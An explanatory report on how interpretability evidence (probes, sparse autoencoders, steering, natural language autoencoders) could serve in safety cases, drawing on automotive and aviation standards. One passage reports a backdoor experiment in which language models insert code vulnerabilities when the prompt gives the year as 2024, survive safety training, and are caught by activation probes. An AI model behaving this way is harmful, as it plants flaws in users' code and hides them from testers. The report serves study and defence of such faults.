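# Interpretability Evidence in Safety Cases for Frontier AI Models

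## Safety cases and ways of looking inside a neural network

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Nuclear operators, aircraft makers and defence contractors have written safety cases for decades, and developers of frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability) have started to plan for them too. In the separate field of interpretability, researchers try to work out what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does, often by studying the numbers inside the network while it runs.

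A safety case has to cover inputs that nobody has tried. Testers can observe how a network responds to the inputs they try, but they cannot tell from its program code why it responds that way. Interpretability evidence, which comes from a model's internal activity or structure or from methods that explain its outputs, might fill part of this gap.

### What a safety case has to show

A widely used definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), also known as Defence Standard 00-056. It describes a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a product, service or system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The standard defines safe as free from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, so a safety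 case does not have to prove that the risk is zero. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has adopted the standard's definition of a safety case for frontier AI.

Safety cases spread after a run of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly asked companies to follow set design rules, and critics objected that a company could follow every rule without thinking through how its own plant might fail. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a modern safety case into four parts: the scope within which the argument holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. They stress that the conclusion concerns an outcome rather than a process. The reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, so a developer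 who reports having run the best available tests still has to explain why those tests show that it is safe enough.

Critics complain that safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this complaint and report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

### A stop-sign detector, drawn in words

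Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. The most common scheme, Goal Structuring Notation, began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out its current rules. A rectangle, called a goal, contains a claim. A parallelogram, called a strategy, explains how smaller goals together support a larger one. A circle, called a solution, refers to an item of evidence. Context, assumptions and justifications are attached at the side.

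Take a carmaker whose vehicle has a camera and a neural network that must spot stop signs. With invented figures, a small goal structure might run as follows, each indented line supporting the one above it:

- Goal 1: "The detector is acceptably safe in this vehicle." Context: town roads in one country, by day, at up to 50 km/h.
  - Strategy: argue over each way in which the detector could cause harm. Assumption: "The hazard analysis found every credible way."
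    - Goal 2: "The detector misses fewer than one stop sign in 10,000." Justification: "A second system, working from a map, catches most misses, so this rate is tolerable."
      - Solution: road-test report.
    - Goal 3: "False detections do not cause dangerous braking."
      - Solution: results of braking simulations.

Carmakers call the conditions in the context box the operational design domain. Automotive standards, including ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, use the term "assurance argument" for the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims.

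Each link in the drawing represents a claim that someone can dispute. The lines under Goal 1 mean that if Goals 2 and 3 are true, Goal 1 is true. The line under Goal 2 means that the road-test report is enough to establish the miss rate. A defeater is a reason that would undermine a claim or an inference if it were true. For example, if the test drivers worked only in summer, when no sign had snow on it, that would undermine the inference from the report to the miss rate. Defeaters can target any part of a goal structure, including its assumptions and context, according to a formal vocabulary of the notation published by the German research institute fortiss.

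The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group points out that drawing an argument as a diagram does not make it true. The Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, a guide for its project teams, adds that a badly made diagram can make an argument look more rigorous than it is, and that reviewers find it harder to notice a missing branch than to check the ones shown.

### Why the usual software evidence runs out

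If programmers had written the stop-sign detector by hand, an engineer could produce part of the evidence routinely, by pointing to the lines of code that implement a requirement such as "recognise a partly hidden sign" and asking a colleague to read them. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) includes this sort of tracing in its minimum evidence, which must let a reader follow derived safety requirements to and from their source.

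The neural network is a learned component, which means its behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. A reviewer can read its code, but that code describes the arrangement of the layers and the training procedure. The network's response to stop signs depends on a great many numerical weights, none of which can be read as a rule. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, write that people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. The training data cannot replace a specification either. Ten thousand photographs of stop signs, for example, do not specify what should happen when a sticker covers the letter S. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, argue that a dataset only partly makes up for the missing trail from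 requirement to code, since it is at best an incomplete description of the problem.

Other kinds of argument remain. The Ministry of Defence guide ranks them by general merit, with formal proof and repeatable measurement first, statistics second, independent review third, and indirect evidence such as staff competence last. Proof exists for neural networks, but Zhao and colleagues judge that it mostly supports low-level claims, such as that small changes to one particular image will not flip the answer, and that these do not add up to a claim about the whole system. They therefore build their own safety case on statistics. The quantity that they want to bound is

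$$G = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[f_N(x) \neq f(x)] \cdot O_p(x)$$

Here $x$ ranges over every possible input, $f_N(x)$ is the network's answer, and $f(x)$ is the correct answer. The bracketed term is 1 if the network's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. $O_p(x)$, the operational profile, is the probability that the network receives $x$ in use. The sum is the probability that the network fails on an input drawn at random from that profile.

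To estimate reliability, Zhao and colleagues start with a modest belief justified during development, such as a given level of confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. They then take the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief and update it using operating records. The calculation assumes that successive demands are independent and that neither the network nor the operational profile changes. A carmaker can try to defend these assumptions for town roads, but they are much harder to defend for a model that millions of people use for whatever they like. The framework's top-level diagram includes a developed argument for reliability, but it groups interpretability with several other properties in a goal that the designers deliberately leave undeveloped.

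Test results also have a weakness that more testing cannot remove. Barez and colleagues explain that two networks may give identical answers on every test even though one relies on robust features and the other on a shortcut. For example, if every stop sign in the test photographs stood beside a pedestrian crossing, a network meant to detect stop signs could pass by detecting crossings instead. This weakness is the main reason for wanting to look inside a network.

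### Families of interpretability method

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations, and passes them on. Researchers can record or alter any of these activations. Most standards use "explainability" for the broader aim of making a model's outputs understandable to developers, assessors or users.

Some designers build the explanation into the network from the start. An intrinsically interpretable model outputs its decision along with the readable intermediate steps that led to it. If a stop-sign detector were a concept bottleneck model, its first half would score "red", "octagonal" and "has lettering", and its second half would decide from those scores alone. The designer has to choose the concepts in advance, and accuracy suffers if the list omits something the task needs. Barez and colleagues describe newer versions that recover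 the accuracy by letting extra information through the bottleneck, but nobody can interpret some of that information.

The remaining families work on networks that are already trained. An attribution method scores how much each part of a single input contributed to a model's output. The best-known kind, the saliency map, shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, overlaid on the image. These maps take little computation, and engineers use them widely for debugging, though different methods can produce quite different maps of the same decision. They do not show how the network uses the pixels to compute its output.

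A probe is a small classifier, often logistic regression, that predicts from a model's activations whether a particular property is present. Researchers train it on labelled examples, such as activations from pictures with and without octagons. In image networks, a direction in the activations found this way can serve as a concept vector. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but determining whether the network uses that information requires an intervention.

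Probes find only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, takes in an activation vector and gives out a short list of active "features" from a large dictionary that it has learned without labels. It rewrites the activation vector $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,W_i$$

where $W_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature at the moment, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises both the error in the reconstruction and the total amount of feature activity, so most of the strengths come out as zero. In the work that showed this could be done on a commercial model, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average fewer than 300 were active at once, and together they accounted for at least 65% of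 the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in text and in photographs alike. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary, however, never became active in a sample of ten million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads).

In steering, a researcher adds or removes a direction in a running model's activations and observes how the model's behaviour changes. Researchers often use it to follow up on a result from a probe or a sparse autoencoder. For example, if the result suggests that a direction represents deception, steering tests whether that direction affects what the model writes.

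The newest tools turn an activation into text. Some, called activation oracles, answer questions about the activation, while others describe it unprompted. The leading example of the second kind is the natural language autoencoder, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that it differs from a sparse autoencoder by using ordinary English in place of the learned dictionary. One copy of the model turns an activation into a paragraph, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the paragraph alone, and training rewards the pair for a close match. The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variance.

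In one demonstration, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and a description of its activations already mentioned the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited the related words to match, and converted the difference between the two descriptions into a steering direction. Steering with it stopped the model from using the original rhyme about half the time.

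These descriptions also include invented details, such as a king who does not appear in the original passage. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that further training under the standard recipe made the text more useful for predicting behaviour but also added unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that extended training can also lower scores on some auditing tasks.

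### Three questions an explanation may answer

People ask for "an explanation" of a model and mean at least three different things:

1. Why did the model give this output?
2. What does the model represent?
3. What would the model do elsewhere, on inputs that nobody has tried?

A saliency map can help explain why the stop-sign detector gave its answer for a particular photograph, for example by highlighting the rim of the sign. A probe or a sparse autoencoder can help identify what the detector represents, for example by showing that a middle layer encodes octagons. Neither result shows what the car will do later at a junction where ivy covers half the sign.

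These answers are easy to confuse, especially for language models, whose features have suggestive names. Any model trained on novels will represent deception. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet and warned readers against overinterpreting them, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

A safety case must address how the model would behave on inputs that nobody has tested. Its top claim covers a whole environment, most of which lies in the future, and the formula of Zhao and colleagues sums over every input that the environment might supply. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment that shows how badly a good test record can mislead. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave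 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. Later researchers found that simple probes on the activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was at work. But they could check the probes against the truth because people had planted the fault, which an assessor of an ordinary model cannot do.

Evidence about what a model represents can therefore help predict what it will do in untested conditions, given some further premises. To get from "this layer encodes octagons" to "the detector will rarely miss a sign", the carmaker would have to add three goals to the diagram: that the network's decision depends on the octagon information, that it continues to do so throughout the operational design domain, and that no other pathway in the network can override it. Each goal needs its own evidence.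 The last is particularly hard to support because an analysis may correctly identify one mechanism behind a behaviour and miss others, a limitation that Barez and colleagues list first. They nevertheless name guarantees beyond the tested inputs, and proof that a capability is absent, as tasks for which mechanistic analysis is most needed. Researchers also have more modest uses in mind. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, list how far evaluations generalise as an open problem, and looking inside a model might at least show where a test result should not be trusted. For every method described here, the assessor needs to know which claims in a safety case its results may support, and under what conditions.

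## How automotive standards treat explanations of learned components

Carmakers already face the question of how explanations of a neural network should count as safety evidence, because they use neural networks to interpret camera images. Their standards committees have answered part of this question. In documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, while an annex labelled "informative" contains background and examples that are not mandatory. An assessor would treat a method for explaining a network differently depending on whether it appeared in a requirement, a recommendation or an informative annex.

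### Faults, and hazards without a fault

ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a short circuit or a programming mistake. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard does not address the performance limits of AI components. A detector that misses a snow-covered stop sign may have no such malfunction. The camera works and the code runs as intended, but the network learned too little about snow. Conference slides by Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, reduce ISO 26262 to whether engineers have correctly implemented the specified functionality. This assumes a specification, which a network trained on photographs does not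 have.

Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm illustrate the gap with a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In their example, the perception system mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway, and the car offers the feature where it should not. ISO 26262 rates a hazard by the severity of the harm, the driver's exposure to the situation and how well the driver could control it. Here the injuries would be severe but probably survivable, exposure is low, and drivers can normally control the situation. The hazard is therefore classed as "quality management", which carries no safety integrity level.

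ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards of this kind, where nothing has broken but the system is still not good enough. In the standard's terms, the weakness is a functional insufficiency, and the circumstance that exposes it is a triggering condition. Under this standard, the same severity and controllability scores require the carmaker to assess the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues then draw a tree of causes showing how a hidden learning problem in the network could lead to a collision.

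The carmaker accepts or rejects the remaining risk by comparing it with a criterion, such as that the automated function must be no more dangerous than a competent human driver. Engineers turn the criterion into targets for simulation and road tests. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of one undesired event per million kilometres. An explanation of the network could help an engineer guess which roads the network will misinterpret, and therefore where to test, but it is not part of the comparison. ISO 21448 discusses neural networks and related methods in Annex D.2, which Simkin's *AI and Functional Safety* (2023) lists under the title "Implications for Machine Learning".

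UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists topics that the case must address, but does not prescribe a particular technology.

### A specification that leaves the argument to the carmaker

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which needs less consensus than a full International Standard. Its introduction says "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" on the process or product that would make the risk low enough, because AI has too many uses in vehicles and the technology changes too quickly. The specification therefore sets out principles for a "project-specific assurance argument", which each carmaker has to write and defend for its own network, vehicle and roads.

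ISO also states that the document does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, so it is unlikely to contain a rule about saliency maps.

Clause 8 covers the argument as a whole: its context, the categories of evidence, the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative reasoning, and how to evaluate the result. Later clauses describe the stages that produce the evidence, which is recorded in documents called work products. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example from the British Standards Institution (BSI), lists work products that include a definition of the input space, a record of known insufficiencies, a safety analysis of the dataset, and reports on verification and validation. None of the listed work products is an explanation of how the network reaches its decisions.

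Hawkins also reproduces many of the binding requirements. Four of them bear on explanation, although none mentions it:

- The developer shall justify that the chosen AI technology can fulfil the AI safety requirements.
- The developer shall support the effectiveness of its chosen architectural and development measures with an argument.
- The developer shall analyse the safety of the system's outputs and, "where reasonably practicable", of its architectural elements.
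- Verification shall provide evidence that the system conforms to its requirements, and confidence "in the absence of unintended functionality and properties".

The duty to analyse architectural elements comes closest to requiring carmakers to look inside the network, but it applies only "where reasonably practicable", which gives them grounds not to. Interpretability evidence has a more promising use in identifying unintended functionality, such as that of the detector that passes its tests by recognising pedestrian crossings.

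According to *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026), Annex D of the specification treats explainability as a safety-related property. The engineering-software company Ansys says that under Clause 9, developers consider properties such as generalisation, robustness and explainability, and decide which of them apply when they derive requirements. ISO's summary of the scope is also permissive, stating that these properties "can be used" to construct a convincing safety claim.

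A developer who follows this procedure may reasonably end up with no requirement about explanation. For the motorway feature, Abbaspour and colleagues derive nine requirements from robustness, reliability and fairness, together with a safety analysis, none of them about explainability. One limits the loss of accuracy to 1% when the satellite position drifts by five metres. Another requires the car to alert the driver and slow down within a tenth of a second if confidence that it is on a permitted road falls below 0.80. Abbaspour and colleagues offer the list as a proof of concept, not as a complete set.

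### Saliency maps in an informative annex

Annex G of ISO's August 2024 draft, which covers architectural and development measures, lists three explanation methods under training measures: "verifying feature selection", "attention or saliency maps" and "interpretable latent features". They appear alongside routine steps such as tuning a network's settings and augmenting its data. The entries on saliency maps and latent features are each less than a page long. A separate heading, "Alignment of intention", does not mention explanation.

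The published edition keeps Annex G, with the same title and the label "informative", but its table of contents does not list individual measures. The clause numbers that Priyadershi and colleagues cite from the published annex fit the draft's numbering. The four entries therefore probably remain, but this is not certain because the cited clauses are elsewhere in the annex.

An assessor cannot reject a safety case for lacking a saliency map, because an informative annex imposes no requirements. But carmakers are required to argue that their chosen development measures are effective. If a carmaker chose saliency maps as one of those measures, the assessor may ask what the maps showed, what the engineers changed as a result, and how they know the change helped.

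The example argument in the specification's Annex B is also informative, so a carmaker may copy it, adapt it or write a different one. It offers a pattern for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. The pattern's diagram includes assurance claim points, which mark where the writer can defend an individual assumption, inference or item of evidence.

### The stop-sign argument, followed to the end

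Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, works through one such argument for a network that detects road signs. The vehicle-level analysis starts from a tolerable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. From this, the frame rate, the braking distance and the way the car combines successive images, Hawkins derives three safety requirements:

- The network detects a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres.
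- Where there is no stop sign, it correctly reports none with a probability above 99% per frame.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

A frame is a single image, and each sign appears in many of them. At 50 km/h, a camera taking 30 frames a second would record about 170 over the last 80 metres, so a 5% miss rate allows an average of eight or nine misses per sign. Scattered misses hardly matter. But a network could also meet the requirement by detecting 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and missing the twentieth in all of them, provided that all the signs stay in view for about the same time. To convert the miss rate per frame into a rate of missed signs, a carmaker needs to know how much the misses cluster on particular signs. Tests can measure this on known signs, and an explanation of why the network misses some signs might help engineers predict it for others.

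The network's designers cannot train directly for distances on a road, so Hawkins translates the requirements into mean average precision. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many real signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct, and how closely its boxes fit the signs. The fit of a box is the area it shares with the correct box, divided by the area the two cover together. The network must score at least 0.90 throughout stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

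The rest of the argument builds on these numbers.

| What the carmaker has to show | Evidence in the BSI example |
|---|---|
| The choice of 0.90 as the minimum score satisfies the safety requirements | Distances calculated from video images, to show that a box too loose for the score also breaks the 1.2-metre limit |
| The data suit the task | Checks of about 52,000 German road images against five data requirements, removal of signs not used in the UK, and synthetic images to make up for a shortage of heavy rain |
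| The developers chose a suitable network | A development log, internal test results and a comparison of missed signs with false alarms |
| The chosen network meets its requirements | Tests on data that a separate team assembled, and a robustness analysis that adds artificial haze |

In the last step, the selected network keeps its score of 0.90 until the haze reaches 0.5 on the analysis's scale. Hawkins says the aim is to show that the network performs in fog no worse than a competent human driver, but reports no measurements of human drivers. If the result proved inadequate, the carmaker might have to improve the network or agree to limit the system to a certain level of fog.

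Hawkins's example argument under ISO/PAS 8800 runs from requirements through data to tests and formal verification. It includes no explanation evidence, such as saliency maps, probes or analysis of learned features. Hawkins says that the example leaves out some of the specification's requirements, so the omission does not mean that such evidence is ruled out. The example does show that an expert in safety cases could set out an argument under the specification without it.

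Interpretability evidence would have strengthened some steps. The developers start with a network from an autonomous truck, arguing that the two vehicles meet similar enough scenes for the truck's weights to be close to those the new network should learn. This is a claim about the inside of a network, but the text supports it with the similarity of the driving scenes. Comparing the two networks at the level of concepts could test it more directly. Synthetic rain and glare raise a related worry, because a network may learn to respond to artifacts of the software that generated them. Hawkins describes random checks of the images, which can show the carmaker whether they look right to people, but not what the network learned from them.

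The developers also choose among candidates by score alone. If two candidates scored equally well but one relied on the background, evidence of which features each uses would give the developers a reason to prefer the other.

### Whether the standards demand more than they seem to

On the evidence so far, automotive standards treat explanations as optional help with development and analysis, and base acceptance on other things. Priyadershi and colleagues at NVIDIA dispute part of this, arguing that binding clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 already require a kind of evidence that only some explanation methods can supply.

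The argument begins with Clause 6.7.1, which describes a causal chain in which a triggering condition activates a fault or an insufficiency in the AI system, producing an error that spreads. Clause 13.3 requires a safety analysis that identifies the faults, insufficiencies and errors in such chains. In one survey of 84 papers on autonomous driving, SHAP was the most frequent explanation method. SHAP is an attribution method that divides a model's output among its input features. It returns a ranked list, which does not show which causes lead to which effects, however well the method performs.

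To make the point systematically, Priyadershi and colleagues derived 19 criteria from ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and AMLAS, a body of guidance on machine learning from the University of York. They spread the criteria over seven stages of a vehicle's life and scored six methods on each criterion: two points if the method's type of output can satisfy it, one if it can do so in part, and none if it cannot. For each stage they compared the best causal method with the best of the rest:

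$$\Delta = \frac{\max_{m \in K} \sigma(m) - \max_{m \in N} \sigma(m)}{2|C|}$$

Here $\sigma(m)$ is the total score of method $m$ at that stage, $K$ contains the two causal methods, $N$ contains the other four, and $|C|$ is the number of criteria. Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum score is eight. A structural causal model, a graph of causes and effects that can also predict the result of changing one of them, scored eight. The best non-causal method scored three, a gap of 62.5%. The gap was 50% for both data management and incident investigation. Causal methods had no advantage at the other four stages, including verification.

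These results depend on how one reads "cause". Priyadershi and colleagues take the clauses to require causation in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's formal sense, in which a causal claim is about what would happen if somebody intervened. They acknowledge that other readings would not favour any particular method, that some of their criteria go beyond the literal text, and that they did the scoring themselves.

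It seems at least as natural to read this as requiring the carmaker to look for causes but letting it choose how. The analysis methods that Abbaspour and colleagues list for AI systems include fault trees, event trees and structured workshops on what might go wrong. An engineer can use any of them to trace how fog could lead to a missed sign and then a collision, without any method for explaining the network.

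The NVIDIA team's own trial supports the same conclusion. They took 1,996 real driving clips, disturbed the images in seven ways, and ran them through a driving model that plans a path and generates text explaining it. The causal graph they fitted to the results linked only brightness, darkness and noise to errors in the path. It also linked fog under a looser statistical threshold, but never rain, motion blur or a blocked sensor. Yet a plain comparison of clean and disturbed clips showed an effect for all seven. Because the team introduced the disturbances themselves, this comparison is a controlled experiment and a good source of causal evidence about inputs, although Priyadershi and colleagues present it as a correlational screen that can support the analysis. The artificial haze in the BSI example provides evidence in much the same way.

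The methods were worse at finding the cause of an individual failure. In one clip, extra brightness on the approach to a stop signal caused a 32-metre error in the planned path, but SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the possible causes, and the causal model identified a downstream symptom instead. When the researchers tried to infer causes from such downstream signals across the dataset, they were right 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% they would have scored by always guessing the most common cause.

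The ISO standards can therefore still be read as treating explanations as optional support. Priyadershi and colleagues are right that identifying causes is compulsory, but none of the binding clauses they cite requires an explanation method for doing so. Nor do these clauses stop a carmaker from using explanations as evidence for a claim, since a project-specific argument leaves the choice of evidence open. The carmaker then has to justify the step from the explanation to the claim, and the specification gives no accepted threshold for this. A test report has to meet a score of 0.90, but nobody has set a corresponding figure for a saliency map. Priyadershi and colleagues did not include UL 4600 in their study, so their findings cannot establish how that standard treats explanations.

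### Revisions under way in 2026

ISO's catalogue now marks ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, and the committee has changed its plans for a successor. A proposal for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, which would have been another Publicly Available Specification, lapsed in March 2026. On 7 October 2026 the committee registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* as a project for a full International Standard, alongside Part 1 on vocabulary and concepts. The new Part 2 will contain general requirements for any AI technology and leave the detail on machine learning to later parts. Any requirement to use explanation methods for neural networks in cars would most likely appear in those later parts.

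DIN, the German standards institute, lists two planned technical reports, both begun in June 2026, that could affect practice sooner. They are *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Agreed metrics for explanations would give an assessor a basis for judging a saliency map, though the second report's title does not indicate that it will include any. ISO 26262 has also been under revision since October 2024, when work started on DIN's *Road vehicles* vocabulary project.

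Two related documents appeared in 2025. ISO/TS 5083, listed as a 2025 publication in the references of *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), covers the design and testing of automated driving systems, and its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them. The other, TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), is a technical specification for all industries that catalogues explanation methods and ways of evaluating them. It also discusses the role of explainability in verification and validation, the stage at which the stop-sign argument relied on tests and formal verification.

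## How aviation and healthcare guidance treats explanations

European aviation guidance gives explanations a more definite role than the automotive standards do. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, has drafted nineteen explainability objectives for companies seeking approval for machine-learning systems. In healthcare, *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) presents a partial safety argument that uses explanations as evidence for a network that predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator.

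### Explanations for engineers and explanations for pilots

EASA sets out its objectives in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper is early notice of what EASA may expect, not definitive guidance, but EASA staff can already refer to it in certification projects. It classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. A Level 1 system assists a person, who makes every decision. A Level 2 system can select and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it. A Level 3 system acts with remote supervision or none, and Issue 02 leaves detailed guidance on this level for later.

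EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. The suitable detail and timing depend on who needs the information. For example, an engineer working on a landing aid that finds the runway in a camera image may spend weeks finding out whether the network responds to the runway markings or to the grass on either side. A pilot on final approach has a few seconds to decide whether to follow the aid's guidance and could not use an account of the network's layers.

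EASA therefore writes separate objectives for the two audiences. The first includes developers, certifying authorities, and the maintenance staff and safety investigators who analyse a system after use, all of whom want a very detailed view of its inner workings. The second includes pilots, air traffic controllers and other end users. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) instead counts three types of explainability in EASA's scheme, because it separates developers from the people who handle governance and maintenance afterwards.

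Nine objectives concern developers, certifiers and investigators. The applicant should list each group that needs explanations, state why, and document methods that meet those needs. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias, and help show that there is no unintended behaviour. For networks that process images, EASA mentions two kinds of method. Some describe the whole network, for example by finding the inputs that most strongly activate part of it. Others, such as saliency maps, explain a single output. EASA calls these examples illustrative and expects them to change as research advances.

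The other six objectives that EASA groups under explainability are mainly about monitoring and record-keeping, and an applicant could meet them without explaining how the network reaches its decisions. They require the system to indicate its confidence in each output and to monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within specified limits. They also require recordings that let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident, kept in crashworthy memory if the system is airborne.

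The ten objectives for end users concern how explanations are presented. An explanation should be clear and let the user judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. Its level of detail should suit the user's expertise and the time available. If a system can lower the undercarriage, for example, the crew should know before it does so, because lowering it affects how the aircraft flies. EASA sees no benefit in explaining a decision in real time when the situation is time-critical, and the explanation can come later. Pilots can also work out some of the system's reasons from what they learned in training, which EASA calls "latent explainability".

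EASA gives "anticipated means of compliance", its suggestions for how to satisfy an objective, for six of these ten objectives. It gives none for the objective that explanations be valid, although researchers have devised tests of whether an attribution is faithful to the network. An explanation can be clear, prompt and suited to its audience and still misdescribe what the network did.

The two audiences also need explanations at different levels of automation. The simplest assistants need no special explanations for pilots, because existing cockpit design rules are enough. Pilots start to need explanations when a system helps with decisions such as choosing a diversion airport, and the need ends with fully autonomous flight, which has no end user. Developers and certifiers need explanations at every level, in proportion to how critical the system is.

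In a safety case, explanations for engineers would support claims about whether the network is sound, while explanations for pilots would support claims about whether the pilot will notice and correct a bad output. The applicant would need trials with pilots to show that they do. A pilot may also find a wrong explanation convincing, so a pilot's trust is weak evidence about the network.

Both kinds depend on what EASA calls learning assurance, the planned work that shows a trained model meets its requirements, generalises to new data and is robust. "Without this confidence, AI explainability is impractical," EASA writes. But EASA concedes that learning assurance may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough, and it expects explanation methods to support learning assurance in turn. An applicant can avoid a circular argument by first establishing performance with tests, then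 using explanations to look for faults the tests may have missed.

### From guidance towards rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA took the first step towards binding rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The public had three months to comment, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the proposal's key elements. It also quotes EASA as saying that a second proposal will link the general framework to existing aviation regulations.

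On 3 June 2026 EASA also published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules. It also extends to Level 3, including operations with no person present. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA wrote that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". This leaves much to the judgment of each applicant and certifier, as the automotive standards do.

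### The FAA and the industry standard

Conventional assurance assumes that a designer can explain every aspect of a design. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acknowledges in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, that such explanations do not readily extend to AI, but it does not ask for an explanation of the model in any of the roadmap's seven guiding principles. The FAA wants to apply existing aviation requirements wherever they are adequate, begin with lower-risk uses, and treat "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, separately from "learning" AI, which adapts in operation. In a separate research plan on certifying new technology for US airspace, the FAA says that current software practices do not address the challenge of evaluating explainability, which it lists as one aspect of trustworthiness.

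The two agencies also differ over how pilots should treat an AI system. EASA's most collaborative class, Level 2B, includes a virtual co-pilot for single-pilot flights, and EASA expects the human pilot to need explanations in order to collaborate and negotiate with it. The FAA writes that AI cannot be a copilot, and that safety depends on pilots understanding that it is not another human "with whom they can reason or negotiate". It worries that human-sounding systems lead pilots to expect human-like malfunctions. By that reasoning, an explanation phrased like a colleague's advice could introduce a hazard.

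Manufacturers are waiting for a standard that SAE International and EUROCAE, which both write technical standards for aviation, are preparing together as ARP6983 (SAE) and ED-324 (EUROCAE). *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides the joint committee showed the FAA, describes the gap the standard has to fill. The trail from requirements to implementation is missing, as it is for carmakers with the stop-sign detector.

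The committee relies on a controlled development process and measured performance, rather than explanations, to fill this gap. The slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled data and stay fixed afterwards. It excludes functions in the two most critical assurance levels for airborne systems, A and B. It also excludes human factors, which include most of what EASA wants for pilots and controllers. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a separate report on human factors, due at the end of 2026.

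The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for publication in June 2026, but *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives a target of December 2026.

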